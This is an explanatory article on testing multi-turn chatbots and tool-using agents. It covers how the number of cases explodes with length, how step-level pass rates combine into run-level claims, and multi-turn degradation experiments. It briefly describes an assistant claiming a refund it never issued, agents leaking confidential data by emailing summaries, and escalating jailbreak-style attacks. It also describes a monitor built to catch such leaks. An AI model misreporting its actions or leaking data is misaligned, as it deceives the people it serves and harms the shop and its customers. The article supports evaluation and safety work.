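# Testing conversations and agent runs: how the number of cases grows with length, and whether tests of single steps support claims about whole runs

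## How the number of possible conversations and runs grows with length

A large language model is a program that continues the text it receives, one word fragment (a *token*) at a time. Companies use these models in chatbots, which hold conversations, and in agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, such as a database search or a payment system, and reading the results. Developers test both before release. The simplest test is one prompt and a rule for grading the answer, and most tests of early language models took that form. A system that acts over many turns or tool calls can reach far more situations than any list of prompts contains, so it is unclear what good results on single steps show about a whole conversation.

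### A refund assistant and the terms for testing it

Suppose an online shop's customer-service assistant has six tools, which let it check a customer's identity, look up an order, look up a delivery, read the refund policy, issue a refund, and pass the customer to a human colleague. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The assistant asks for the order number, checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, issues the refund, and writes to confirm. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a sample test for nearly the same assistant. To pass, the agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100, send a confirmation, and finish within ten turns.

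A *turn* is one user message and the system's reply to it. Within a turn, the model may take several *steps*. A step is one action, usually a tool call, and its result. The *trajectory*, or run, is the whole record in order, and the *history* is everything the model can see from before the current turn or step. Usage varies between papers. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) counts each user message, each reply and each tool call towards the number of turns, so readers need to know what a published turn count includes before they can interpret it.

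The *state* is the history plus whatever in the outside world affects the next step, here the shop's orders and payments. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, defines state in the same two parts, as a log of the interaction and the contents of the databases. If a warehouse clerk cancels the order while the customer is typing, the state changes but the history does not, and the assistant will detect the change only if it looks the order up again.

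A *step-level test* gives the model a fixed history and grades its next step. For example, the tester might write a conversation in which the customer has passed the identity check and the order record shows a damaged kettle, then check that the next tool call refunds the right amount. A *trajectory-level test* runs the system from start to end, often with a second language model playing the customer, and grades the whole run. The benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) grades the final state of the database and what the agent told the user. Checking the database matters because an assistant can write that it has issued a refund when it hasn't.

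Testing whole runs is the more natural way to check a claim about them, but it costs more. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services, describes tests of the complete agent as slow, expensive, hard to automate and of little help in finding the cause of a failure. These drawbacks are a large part of why people test single steps instead.

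### The count

A tester might sort everything a customer could write into 20 kinds of message, such as asking for a refund, giving an order number, disputing a charge or changing the subject. A conversation with two customer turns can then go 20 × 20 = 400 ways, and one with *n* customer turns can go 20^*n* ways. Eight turns give 20^8, or about 2.6 × 10^10, conversations, which would take about 800 years to test at one per second.

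The number of possible runs grows faster with tool calls. If each of the six tools can return five kinds of result (success, no match, permission refused, timeout or garbled data), every step has 30 possibilities. Twelve steps give 30^12, or about 5 × 10^17, possible runs. Testing them at one per second would take longer than the universe has existed.

| Length | Conversations, 20 kinds of message per turn | Time to try every conversation at one a second | Runs, 30 call-and-result pairs per step |
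|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 seconds | 30 |
| 2 | 400 | 7 minutes | 900 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 2 days | 810,000 |
| 8 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 800 years | 6.6 × 10^11 |
| 12 | 4.1 × 10^15 | 130 million years | 5.3 × 10^17 |

Neither eight turns nor twelve steps is unusually long. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025) reports an average of 13.5 turns per dialogue in MultiWOZ, an older collection of task-oriented conversations. That is about seven exchanges if the figure counts each speaker's message separately. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) lets simulated customer-service episodes run to 30 turns. The conversation column also undercounts the possibilities, because it includes only one assistant reply to each message, and a language model normally picks its words partly at random.

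Real test suites run into the same multiplication on a smaller scale. Barres and colleagues built telecom support tasks by combining elementary faults from 15 groups, such as a phone left in airplane mode. The combinations came to 2,285 tasks, from which they drew 114. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaT²*, paired 126 statements about an agent's policy with 91 ways of altering a test. That makes 11,466 pairs, and one run of their test generator could try 400. (Covering every order of just a few chosen events is much cheaper, and some suites do that instead.)

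The number of possible exact texts is even larger than the number of kinds of message counted above. It equals the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length in tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a reply of only ten tokens has about 10^47 possible wordings. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, represent the possible replies to a single prompt as a tree that branches at each token, and note that it has too many leaves for anyone to visit them all. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, do a similar calculation for a model's whole input. They estimate that GPT-3, a 2020 model whose maximum input was very short by present standards, has about 10^9632 possible one-token transitions, whereas its training text contained about 5 × 10^11 tokens.

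### Why the raw count proves little

A pocket calculator accepts more input sequences than anyone could try, yet people trust calculators. A count this large therefore doesn't show by itself that a system can't be trusted. Two things reduce the number of cases, one much more than the other.

Most sequences never occur. Customers do not say goodbye eight times in a row, and a competent assistant does not refund an order it has not looked up. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) makes this point about exact texts: only a small part of the vocabulary can sensibly follow a word such as "cat", so the number of plausible texts is far below the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length. But the number of plausible texts is still a smaller base raised to nearly the same power, so excluding implausible sequences only delays the explosion by a few turns. If only 5 of the 20 kinds of message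 are plausible at any point, eight turns give 390,625 conversations, which a tester could get through in under five days. Sixteen turns give 1.5 × 10^11, which would again take thousands of years.

A larger reduction comes from grouping equivalent sequences. Consider a machine that reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is even. There are more than a million strings of length 20, but the machine needs only two internal states, "even" and "odd". Once two strings have led to the same state, the difference between them no longer affects the machine's later reports. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the general principle, known as the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two beginnings are equivalent if every possible continuation gives the same result after either of them, and a finite machine can do the task exactly when this equivalence sorts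 all beginnings into finitely many classes.

If the refund assistant's behaviour depended only on the customer's latest message and the current order record, and a record could take 1,000 forms (paid, shipped, partly refunded, and so on), there would be 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 record-and-message pairs to test. Testing one pair per second would take less than six hours, however long the conversations were.

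This result assumes that the tester can put the assistant into any record and can see everything it carries forward. The W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii devised separately in the 1970s, is the classic way to test software when neither is possible. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends it to less predictable machines. In the W-method, the tester starts from a specification, a finite machine that behaves correctly. Each test begins with inputs that lead to one of the specification's states, followed by a few arbitrary inputs and then a sequence whose outputs distinguish one state from another. If the real system has no more states than the specification and passes every test, it behaves correctly on all of the infinitely many possible input sequences.

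*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives a formula for the number of tests, which is at most on the order of *n*² × *m*^(*e*+1), where *n* is the number of states in the specification, *m* is the number of kinds of input and *e* is the number of extra states that the real system might have. The formula gives about 20 million tests for the shop, with 1,000 states, 20 kinds of message and no extra states. Running them at one per second would take about eight months, though a company could spread them over many machines.

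The bound grows quickly with *e*, because every extra state multiplies it by 20. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, observe that one additional yes/no variable inside a system can double its number of states, so a small *e* is rarely a realistic assumption. For the shop, a single hidden flag recording whether the customer has complained before could add 1,000 states, making the bound far larger than the number of tests anyone could run. A tester still has to assume some limit on the extra states, because a system might behave correctly for as many inputs as the longest test in a finite suite contains and fail on the next one.

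Vaandrager and Melse propose a milder assumption: every state of the real system, however many there are, lies within a few inputs of a situation the tester already knows how to reach. They prove that several standard test suites, including the W-method's, remain complete under this assumption. The amount of testing required then grows with the number of inputs allowed. The assumption seems reasonable for a turnstile or a network protocol, but for the refund assistant it would exclude by assumption a fault that appears only after nine turns of mounting complaint.

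### Why language models lose the saving

By default, a language model works from the full history of a conversation rather than a compact record of its current state. Anthropic describes its programming interface as stateless, so the developer sends the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies, with every request. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines an agent's policy as a function from histories to probabilities of actions. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) treat the history itself as the state. Because each step adds to the history, no state under this definition recurs within a run. They also point out that small differences between two runs, such as a slightly different tool output, can send the agent down different paths even when it always picks its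 most probable next word.

The shop wants the assistant's responses to depend on some of the history. Lin and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who asks for a higher daily cash limit. The right response depends on whether the agent has already raised the limit in the past 24 hours. The worry is that responses will also depend on features that shouldn't matter, such as an apology the assistant made three turns ago. A developer could prevent this by giving the model only the order record and the latest message, but the assistant would then have no access to what the customer had already told it.

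*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly when a tester can merge two histories. They are equivalent for the *agent* if they lead to the same probabilities for all its future actions, under every possible sequence of future observations. They are equivalent for the *environment* if they lead to the same probabilities for all future observations, under every possible sequence of future actions. Two histories can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, two conversations may leave the shop's database in the same state, so that every later tool call would return the same result, while the assistant goes on to behave differently. The figure of 20,000 comes from merging histories by the state of the database, but the tester needs to merge them by the assistant's behaviour, which can't be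 determined by inspecting the database.

A model may still have learned in training to treat equivalent histories alike, which experiments can check. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, based such a test on the Myhill–Nerode idea. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, then took two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. Nearly 100% of the models' next turns were legal, but a model trained on shortest routes treated the two histories alike only about 10% of the time, and one trained on random walks about half the time. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle in a set of small seating puzzles but scored 21% on the same measure. The measure is strict, since one mismatched continuation is enough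 to fail a pair, and the models are old. Still, a high rate of legal moves doesn't show that a model tracks the underlying state. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

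*TurnFlow* (2026) reports similar evidence from conversations, using cases that models consistently failed over several turns. In some of these failures, the model first recognised a limit on capacity, but gave way as the user's demands grew and drew up a plan anyway. When all the user's facts and constraints were put into one prompt with the final request, a substantial share of the failed cases became solvable, while cases that the models had consistently passed mostly still passed. The single prompt is shorter, sets the facts out together and contains none of the model's own replies, so the comparison does not show which of these changes made the failed cases solvable. It does show that a model can succeed or fail on the same requirements depending on how it receives them.

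The tester of the refund assistant may need to cover closer to 20,000 cases or closer to 2.6 × 10^10, and can't determine which by counting alone. The answer depends on whether a step that passes after one history also passes after the other histories the assistant will reach.

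## What theory says about combining step results into a claim about a whole run

Suppose the tester already knows how often the refund assistant fails at each step. Probability theory then gives an exact rule for the whole run. The chance that every step is safe equals the chance that the first step is safe, times the chance that the second is safe if the first was, times the chance that the third is safe if the first two were, and so on. For a run of *k* steps, with S*t* standing for "step *t* is safe" and the upright bar for "given":

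P(run safe) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × … × P(S*k* | S1, …, S*k*−1)

This is the chain rule. It holds however strongly the steps depend on one another, because each factor is conditional on the earlier steps. One minus a factor is the *per-step failure rate*, or hazard, which is the chance that a run fails at that step if it has not failed before.

The rule counts a run as safe only if every step is safe. This suits harms such as paying the wrong person, but it is too strict for ordinary mistakes, since an assistant that looks up the wrong order can look up the right one next.

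### The multiplication rule and the union bound

If every factor in the chain rule is at least *p*, the product over *k* steps is at least *p*^*k*. Under this multiplication rule, small failure rates add up quickly. An assistant that is 99% safe at each step completes 50 steps safely about 61% of the time, and one that is 99.9% safe does so about 95% of the time. To complete 50 steps safely 99% of the time, an assistant can fail at most about once in 5,000 steps.

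The union bound is cruder. The chance of at least one failure in a run is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates, so if each of 50 steps has a 1% failure rate, at least half of all runs have no failures.

| Safe at each step | Safe over 10 steps | Safe over 50 steps | Safe over 200 steps | Union bound, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% | at least 50% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% | at least 95% |
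| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | at least 99.5% |

The union bound has the advantage that it works with the plain failure rate at each step across all runs, whether or not a run had already failed. But that rate doesn't determine how many runs contain a failure. Suppose the assistant fails 1% of the time at each of 50 steps. If no run fails more than once, half of all runs contain a failure. If instead the same 1% of customers confuse the assistant at every step, only 1% of runs do. In the second case the hazard, which is the failure rate among runs that have not yet failed, is 1% at the first step and zero afterwards. A tester can distinguish these patterns only with data from whole runs.

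### Three pass rates that testers can confuse

This arithmetic requires a pass rate for single steps, which could be any of at least three numbers. Suppose the tester writes 200 histories, mostly with polite customers and tidy tool results, and the assistant takes a safe next step in 99% of them. When the assistant runs by itself, its histories also contain repeated lookups and long apologies, and 97% of its steps are safe. In one awkward state, where a customer has two orders for the same kettle and has already had a refund for one, only 60% of its steps are safe.

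Over twelve steps, the multiplication rule turns these three rates into 89%, 69% and 0.2%. The 69% figure estimates how often runs with ordinary customers will be safe, if the rate stays constant throughout the run. The 0.2% figure is a guaranteed minimum even for a customer who somehow steers the assistant back to its weakest state at every step, and it is far too low for other customers. The 89% figure is too high because it reflects the histories the tester chose, and it could just as easily have been too low if the tester had deliberately picked hard cases.

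### When a system leaves the histories it was tested on

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert, have studied how a system's performance on chosen histories differs from its performance on histories it produces itself. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a learned policy influences the situations it later faces, which breaks the usual assumption that training and test cases come from the same source. They showed that errors can then grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result: a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes, on average, over *T* steps of its own.

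The learner sees only situations that the expert would also see until it first departs from what the expert would do, so by the union bound its chance of ever departing is at most *T*ε. After departing, it may face situations its training never covered, and in the worst case it errs at every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*. Multiplying these two bounds gives *T*²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a more precise version of the sum. The first error comes at step *t* with probability ε(1−ε)^(*t*−1), and a learner that never recovers gets all *T*−*t*+1 steps from *t* onward wrong. With ε at 1% and 50 steps, the expected total is about 11 mistakes, compared with half a mistake if the error rate had stayed at 1% throughout. Doubling the length to 100 steps raises the total to about 37.

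Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, much as a language model writes. When the program always receives the correct previous item, it errs 1% of the time. When it receives its own previous output instead, their formula gives about nine mistakes in 50 items.

In testing, the tester's scripted histories replace the expert's. By the first half of the derivation, a 99.9% pass rate on single steps then supports the claim that at least 95% of 50-step runs follow the script from beginning to end, provided that the scripts resemble real runs and only the exact scripted action counts as a pass. But few tests of language models are that strict. The refund assistant may check the delivery before the order, or apologise at greater length than scripted, and a sensible grader will pass both. The assistant has then left the script without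 failing a step, and its score on scripted histories is no longer a guide to how it will do in the rest of the run.

Coding agents do drift in this way. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, took two models that had learned from the runs of a stronger one and ran all three 50 times on ten software bugs. They converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers and measured how far the learners' histories lay from the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. This measures how unlike the histories are, which need not mean that the learners' steps were worse. (Experiments that plant mistakes in a model's history test for that more directly.)

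Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which collects training cases from the learner's own runs. The learner acts, the expert records what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on everything collected so far. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to *u* × *T* × ε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the number of mistakes if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the growth is linear in the length. When a mistake spoils everything after it, *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger brings no improvement. At the shop, the expert can recover quickly from looking up the wrong order, but sending money to a fraudster may be closer to a mistake that spoils the rest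 of the run.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tried DAgger on small coding models. At each turn they randomly chose the teacher or the student to act, choosing the student more often as training went on. Their 4-billion-parameter student fixed 27.3% of the bugs in a standard set, compared with 22.9% for the same model trained only on the teacher's successful runs. They also measured the gap between each model's choices and the teacher's on histories the students had produced. For the model trained on the teacher's runs, the gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 with further training. For the DAgger model, it stayed near 0.10.

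The training method partly determines how bad the quadratic growth is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that copying the expert's runs can give linear growth without any DAgger-style collection, if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner uses one policy for all steps, and training penalises it according to how little probability it gave the expert's action. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can remain. These results assume that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and they concern how many demonstrations it needs. They don't help a tester who has only an error rate measured on scripted histories. As Foster and colleagues note, the bound on whole-run performance derived from that rate is already as tight as it can be, even in problems with just three states.

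DAgger's way of collecting cases does carry over to testing. A tester can run the assistant, save the histories that arise, and grade fresh next steps from them. The failure rate in those cases can be used directly in the union bound. If the tester keeps only histories without a failure so far, the results estimate the hazards in the chain rule. A new model, a reworded instruction or an extra tool changes which histories arise, so the tester then has to collect them again.

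### A guarantee against hostile users

A user who is trying to make the assistant misbehave won't supply average histories, so a guarantee against such a user needs the worst-case rate. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to provide such a guarantee for conversations in which a user wants harmful text. They represent the conversation so far as a point in a mathematical space divided into a safe and an unsafe region. At each turn, the attacker sees the current point and chooses any message within a fixed number of character edits of a reference message. The goal is a lower limit on the chance that the conversation stays safe for *k* turns against the best such attacker.

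The basic guarantee is that a run stays safe for *k* turns with probability at least *p*^*k*, where *p* is the chance of staying safe for one more turn from the worst safe state, under the worst permitted message. This follows from the chain rule, which multiplies one factor per turn, because no factor can be lower than *p*. If *p* is 95%, the guarantee is 60% for ten turns and 36% for 20, and it stays at 90% or above for only two turns.

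Liu and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve on *p*^*k* without assuming something more about the system. Their proof uses a conversation with no memory, in which every turn draws a new state at random, safe with probability *p* whatever the user writes. All *k* turns are therefore safe with probability exactly *p*^*k*. The theorem limits what one can infer from *p*, but it doesn't show that the probability of a real chatbot staying safe falls at this rate.

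They add two kinds of structure to get a better guarantee. The first is *persistence*. Each safe state has a margin, its distance from the unsafe region. A system is persistent if, from every safe state and under every permitted message, the next state has probability at least β of being safe and keeping a fixed fraction of the margin. They show that the conversation then stays safe for *k* turns with probability at least β^*k*, which they present as an improvement whenever β is greater than *p*.

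But β can't be greater than *p*. If every safe state has at least a β chance of staying safe and keeping its margin, then every safe state has at least a β chance of staying safe. *p* is the lowest chance of staying safe from any of those states, so it must be at least β. One illustration in the paper pairs a β of 0.98 with a *p* of 0.9, which is impossible. The formal definitions in its Appendix B don't fix this, because they define *p* over the same states and messages as β.

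A narrower version could work. Another result in the paper derives persistence only for states well inside the safe region. If the definition covered only those states, β could exceed *p*, because *p* would still include risky states near the edge. The guarantee would then last only while the margin stayed large enough. If a conversation starts with ten times the required margin and can lose a fifth of its current margin each turn, the argument covers 11 turns. Liu and colleagues say that the conditions for this result fail in many practical settings, so the guarantee would not apply there.

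Their other structure groups similar conversation states into *modes* and multiplies separate safety rates for turns within a mode and turns that move between modes. In their example, a conversation has 20 turns, three of which change mode, and turns are 98% safe within modes and 70% safe at each change. This gives 24%, compared with 12% from the basic limit when *p* is 0.9. The same objection seems to apply. If turns within every mode are at least 98% safe under every permitted message, *p* is also at least 98%, and the basic limit rises to 67%, well above 24%.

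Appendix B does help in this case. It restricts the rate within a mode to messages that belong to that mode, so messages that change the subject count separately and can be riskier. A *p* of 0.9 is then possible. The true rate for a change of mode can't be 70%, since *p* covers those turns as well, but with 90% instead, the mode calculation gives 52%, up from 12%. This gain depends on a limit on how often the user changes the subject. An attacker who can do so at every turn faces 90% safety each time, and the guarantee falls back to *p*^*k*. The method can also improve on *p*^*k* when the conversation cannot reach the least safe mode from where it starts.

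So the basic limit and the memoryless example still hold, as does the mode calculation for conversations that change subject only a few times. The experiments provide less support than they appear to. Liu and colleagues tested six models, now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4o, they computed a guarantee of 55% over five turns and 32% over ten. They then ran 100 trials of each length with a gradually escalating attack, and the model stayed safe in 78% of the five-turn trials and 62% of the ten-turn trials. Observed safety was above the computed guarantee for every model, but the attacks followed fixed templates, and a weak attack would do little to show that a guarantee is too high. In one simulated check, they computed the guarantee from a safety rate of 96% but gave the simulated system a rate of 99%, so the check was almost certain to pass.

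The guarantees are also calculated from averages, although the theorems require the worst case over all states and messages. The rate within each mode was estimated as the share of 100 randomly edited prompts that drew a safe reply, and β was estimated from a similar sample, with an allowance for sampling error. Using averages instead of worst cases probably explains how Llama 2, one of the six models, could have an estimated β of 0.79 and a *p* of 0.78. Combining modes with persistence also gave Llama 2 a higher five-turn guarantee than modes alone (36% against 34%), which is odd because the proof obtains the combined formula by weakening the modes-only formula.

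Even a correct calculation would cover very little of what users do. The attacker in these experiments may change five characters per message, enough to misspell "lock" or delete a short word. At the shop, this would cover a customer who mistypes "kettle" but not one who falsely reports a second broken kettle.

### Harms that no single step shows

An assistant can also pass at every step and still produce a bad run. For example, a shop's policy might permit refunds of up to 100 without approval. If one customer reports twelve broken items one after another, each from a real order, and the assistant refunds 100 for each, all twelve refunds pass a step-level test. Yet the shop has paid one customer 1,200 without anyone looking into it. The chain rule still correctly gives the probability that every step follows the rule for steps, but that rule doesn't cover large totals paid without review.

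A tester can answer this by adding a running total to the state. If the shop allows 300 per customer per month, the assistant's next refund passes only if it keeps the total at or below 300, so the fourth refund fails. With possible totals of 0, 100, 200 and 300, the 20,000 pairs of order record and message counted earlier become 80,000, which would still take less than a day to test at one per second. The same method works for any harm that becomes complete at an identifiable step, because the tester can always put the whole history into the state and fail the step that completes the harm. However, using the whole history makes the number of cases grow as fast as it did originally, so the method saves work only when a short summary of the history is enough.

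Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, built such a summary for data leaks. For example, an agent may read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary outside the company, even though each action looks reasonable alone. Their state records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone, which makes 60 combinations. They fitted a model of how agents move between levels of risk to runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 office and technical tasks, and used it to predict violations. On 72 runs kept back for testing, their monitor caught 94.7% of the violations and raised a false alarm on 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each action without any memory caught 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%. Showing it the last three actions raised its detection rate only to 57.9% and also increased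 its false alarms.

The comparison favours the monitor, since the labels for violations come from the same three-part state that the monitor tracks. That state doesn't include what the messages say, so an agent that removed all personal details before sending an email could still count as leaking. Dhodapkar and Pishori also found that the current risk level wasn't quite enough to predict the next one, since adding the two previous levels raised the accuracy of the prediction from 75.3% to 83.6%. But adding one previous level made no difference to how many violations the monitor caught.

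*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that each lack the means to reach a forbidden goal can reach it together if the goal requires one ability from each. At the shop, one agent might be able to read card details and another to send email. Checking each agent separately would miss the problem. Checking their combined abilities would find it, provided that someone had listed "card details plus email" as a forbidden combination.

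That condition limits the whole approach, because a tester can't add a total that nobody has thought of. The shop might count refunds per customer and still lose money to several accounts at one address, or to a long series of small discounts. It might also answer ten harmless questions that together reveal where another customer lives. Every step passes in these cases, so the step results don't show that a total is missing.

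### Designs that let step results combine

A developer can sometimes change the system so that step results support a claim about the run. One way is to reset the history so that each step begins with only the order record, the refund total and the latest message. Testing one conversation then also tests every other conversation in which those three things are the same. The model can also write itself a summary to keep some of what the customer said earlier, but the summary becomes part of the state, so the tester has to cover the different summaries the model might write.

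*Resetting* works very well on some tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system divided the work among separate agents and had them vote on each step. By the multiplication rule, even a 50% chance of a perfect run of that length requires an error rate below about one in 1.5 million per step. Voting makes such rates possible. If each vote is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, and the first answer to reach three votes wins, the wrong answer wins about once in 100,000 steps. The errors need to be independent because a state that misleads most of the voters will also make the vote wrong. In the puzzle run, a few steps needed noticeably more rounds of voting. The puzzle also has a small, fully visible state and a definite right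 move, which a dispute over a broken kettle may not have.

Another way is to enforce the order of tool calls in ordinary code. If a program always checks the customer's identity before it makes the refund tool available, no conversation can lead to a refund without that check, and the tester can drop every such history from the count. The same program can hold the running total and refuse the fourth refund. Such a check works equally well after two turns or 200 because it doesn't depend on the model's input. It covers only the rules the developer coded, and the model still chooses which purchase to refund and what to tell the customer.

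Capping the length of a run reduces the remaining risk. At 99.9% safety per step, a cap of twelve steps keeps the chance of a safe run at about 98.8%, and the tester doesn't have to guess how the assistant behaves after histories longer than any in the tests. But a customer who reaches the cap can open a new conversation, so the shop's database has to keep the refund total when the history is cleared.

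## Experiments that change what happened earlier in the run

A single pass rate for steps is enough to predict a whole run only if earlier events don't change how well the model does next. Logs of real runs are a poor guide to whether they do, because mistakes can make a run longer as well as result from its length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Researchers can separate cause from effect by giving a model the same task after different histories and comparing the results.

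### One instruction spread over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. They had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time. The conversation ended when the model gave a right answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, so the model could have several tries.

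The tasks were writing Python code, database queries and tool calls, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Laban and colleagues ran every version of each instruction ten times with each of 15 models, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores averaged 39% lower with split instructions than with whole ones. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote a correct database query 93% of the time from a whole instruction and 46% of the time from a split one.

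Cutting up an instruction changes its wording and might lose information, so the team also gave the models all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. Scores then averaged 95.1% of those for the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

Laban and colleagues divided the drop into two parts, using each model's ten scores on each instruction. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of those scores, roughly what the model achieves in its best runs. *Unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. They conclude that the models kept most of their ability but became much less consistent.

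Four of the six tasks are scored pass/fail, though, and on those the two measures are a poor guide to how often a model succeeds. A model that drops from ten successes in ten runs to three keeps an aptitude of 100, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. It is safer to conclude that most tasks remained possible but success came to depend partly on chance. Turning off most of the randomness in GPT-4o's choice of words cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 with whole instructions, but left it at about 30 with split ones. A tester who runs each conversation once could therefore easily pass an assistant that would fail the same conversation the next time.

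Splitting the instructions into more pieces did little further harm. The team split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, and both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already unreliable with two. With a constant failure rate per turn, the loss would have kept growing with the number of turns, so the multiplication rule describes this kind of failure badly.

### Repeating the request and removing the replies

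In another version of the experiment, the user restated every piece in one last message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1% to 76.6%. The model had scored 90.9% when it received the same list with no conversation before it, so the earlier turns still lowered its score by about 14 points. Restating the earlier pieces at every turn is more realistic, since nobody knows in advance which message will be the last, but it raised the score only to 65.3%.

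Laban and colleagues trace much of the trouble to the models' own replies. The models tended to offer a complete solution too early, guess the missing details and then build on their guesses. At the shop, an assistant that reads "my kettle arrived broken" might assume the customer wants a refund and keep working towards one even after the customer asks for a replacement.

If such guesses lower scores, removing them should raise scores. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, on the same six tasks with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, a small gain compared with the average gap of about 19 points between whole and split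 instructions across the five models.

The average effect was small, but there were large effects in both directions. Scores for tool calls rose by 22 points. Scores for code fell by 13, perhaps because the earlier replies contained code that the model could build on. Padding each "Acknowledged" to the length of the reply it replaced made almost no difference, so a shorter history alone doesn't explain the effect.

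The team also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Of the 157 with pass/fail scores, 48% passed after at least one of these replacements. Some would probably have passed anyway, since each conversation got about six tries and the models don't always give the same answer twice. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more, 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

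### Users who change their minds

Real customers also revise what they want. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) studied this at Microsoft in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. Their simulated users revealed a new detail, corrected an earlier one, or switched to a related task, such as booking a restaurant they had just found. The team built each conversation backwards from an existing test question, so the user's final request was always the original question and the original grading still applied.

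After six changes, two of each kind, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99% to 80.5% on school maths, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on search questions and from 86% to 80% on software bugs, a drop of three bugs out of 50. Three other models fixed no bugs after the changes, but these zeros are hard to interpret because at least one of the models, GPT 5.1, often ran out of its 100 permitted tool calls per turn. Its score may reflect that limit more than any confusion about the request.

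In maths, switching tasks did the most harm. GPT 5.5 scored 87.5% after two switches, 96% after two new details and 97% after two corrections. On database queries after a switch, restating the user's full current request at every turn raised its score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored with a single message.

A customer might also ask about store credit, decide against it and go back to the refund. The right outcome is then the same as if they had never mentioned store credit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested such cases with 414 tasks and eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Their average results were:

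| What the user said | Accuracy, one message | Accuracy, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| The original task only | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| The task plus two clarifying questions | not tested | 51.0% |
| The task plus a change, then accepted it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| The task plus a change, then rejected it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Proposing a change led to new mistakes even when the change was rejected, and about 60% of these mistakes contained the rejected detail. Repeated proposals and rejections did more harm. In a further test with four models, four rounds of proposing and rejecting a change lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 8 points for four rounds of clarification.

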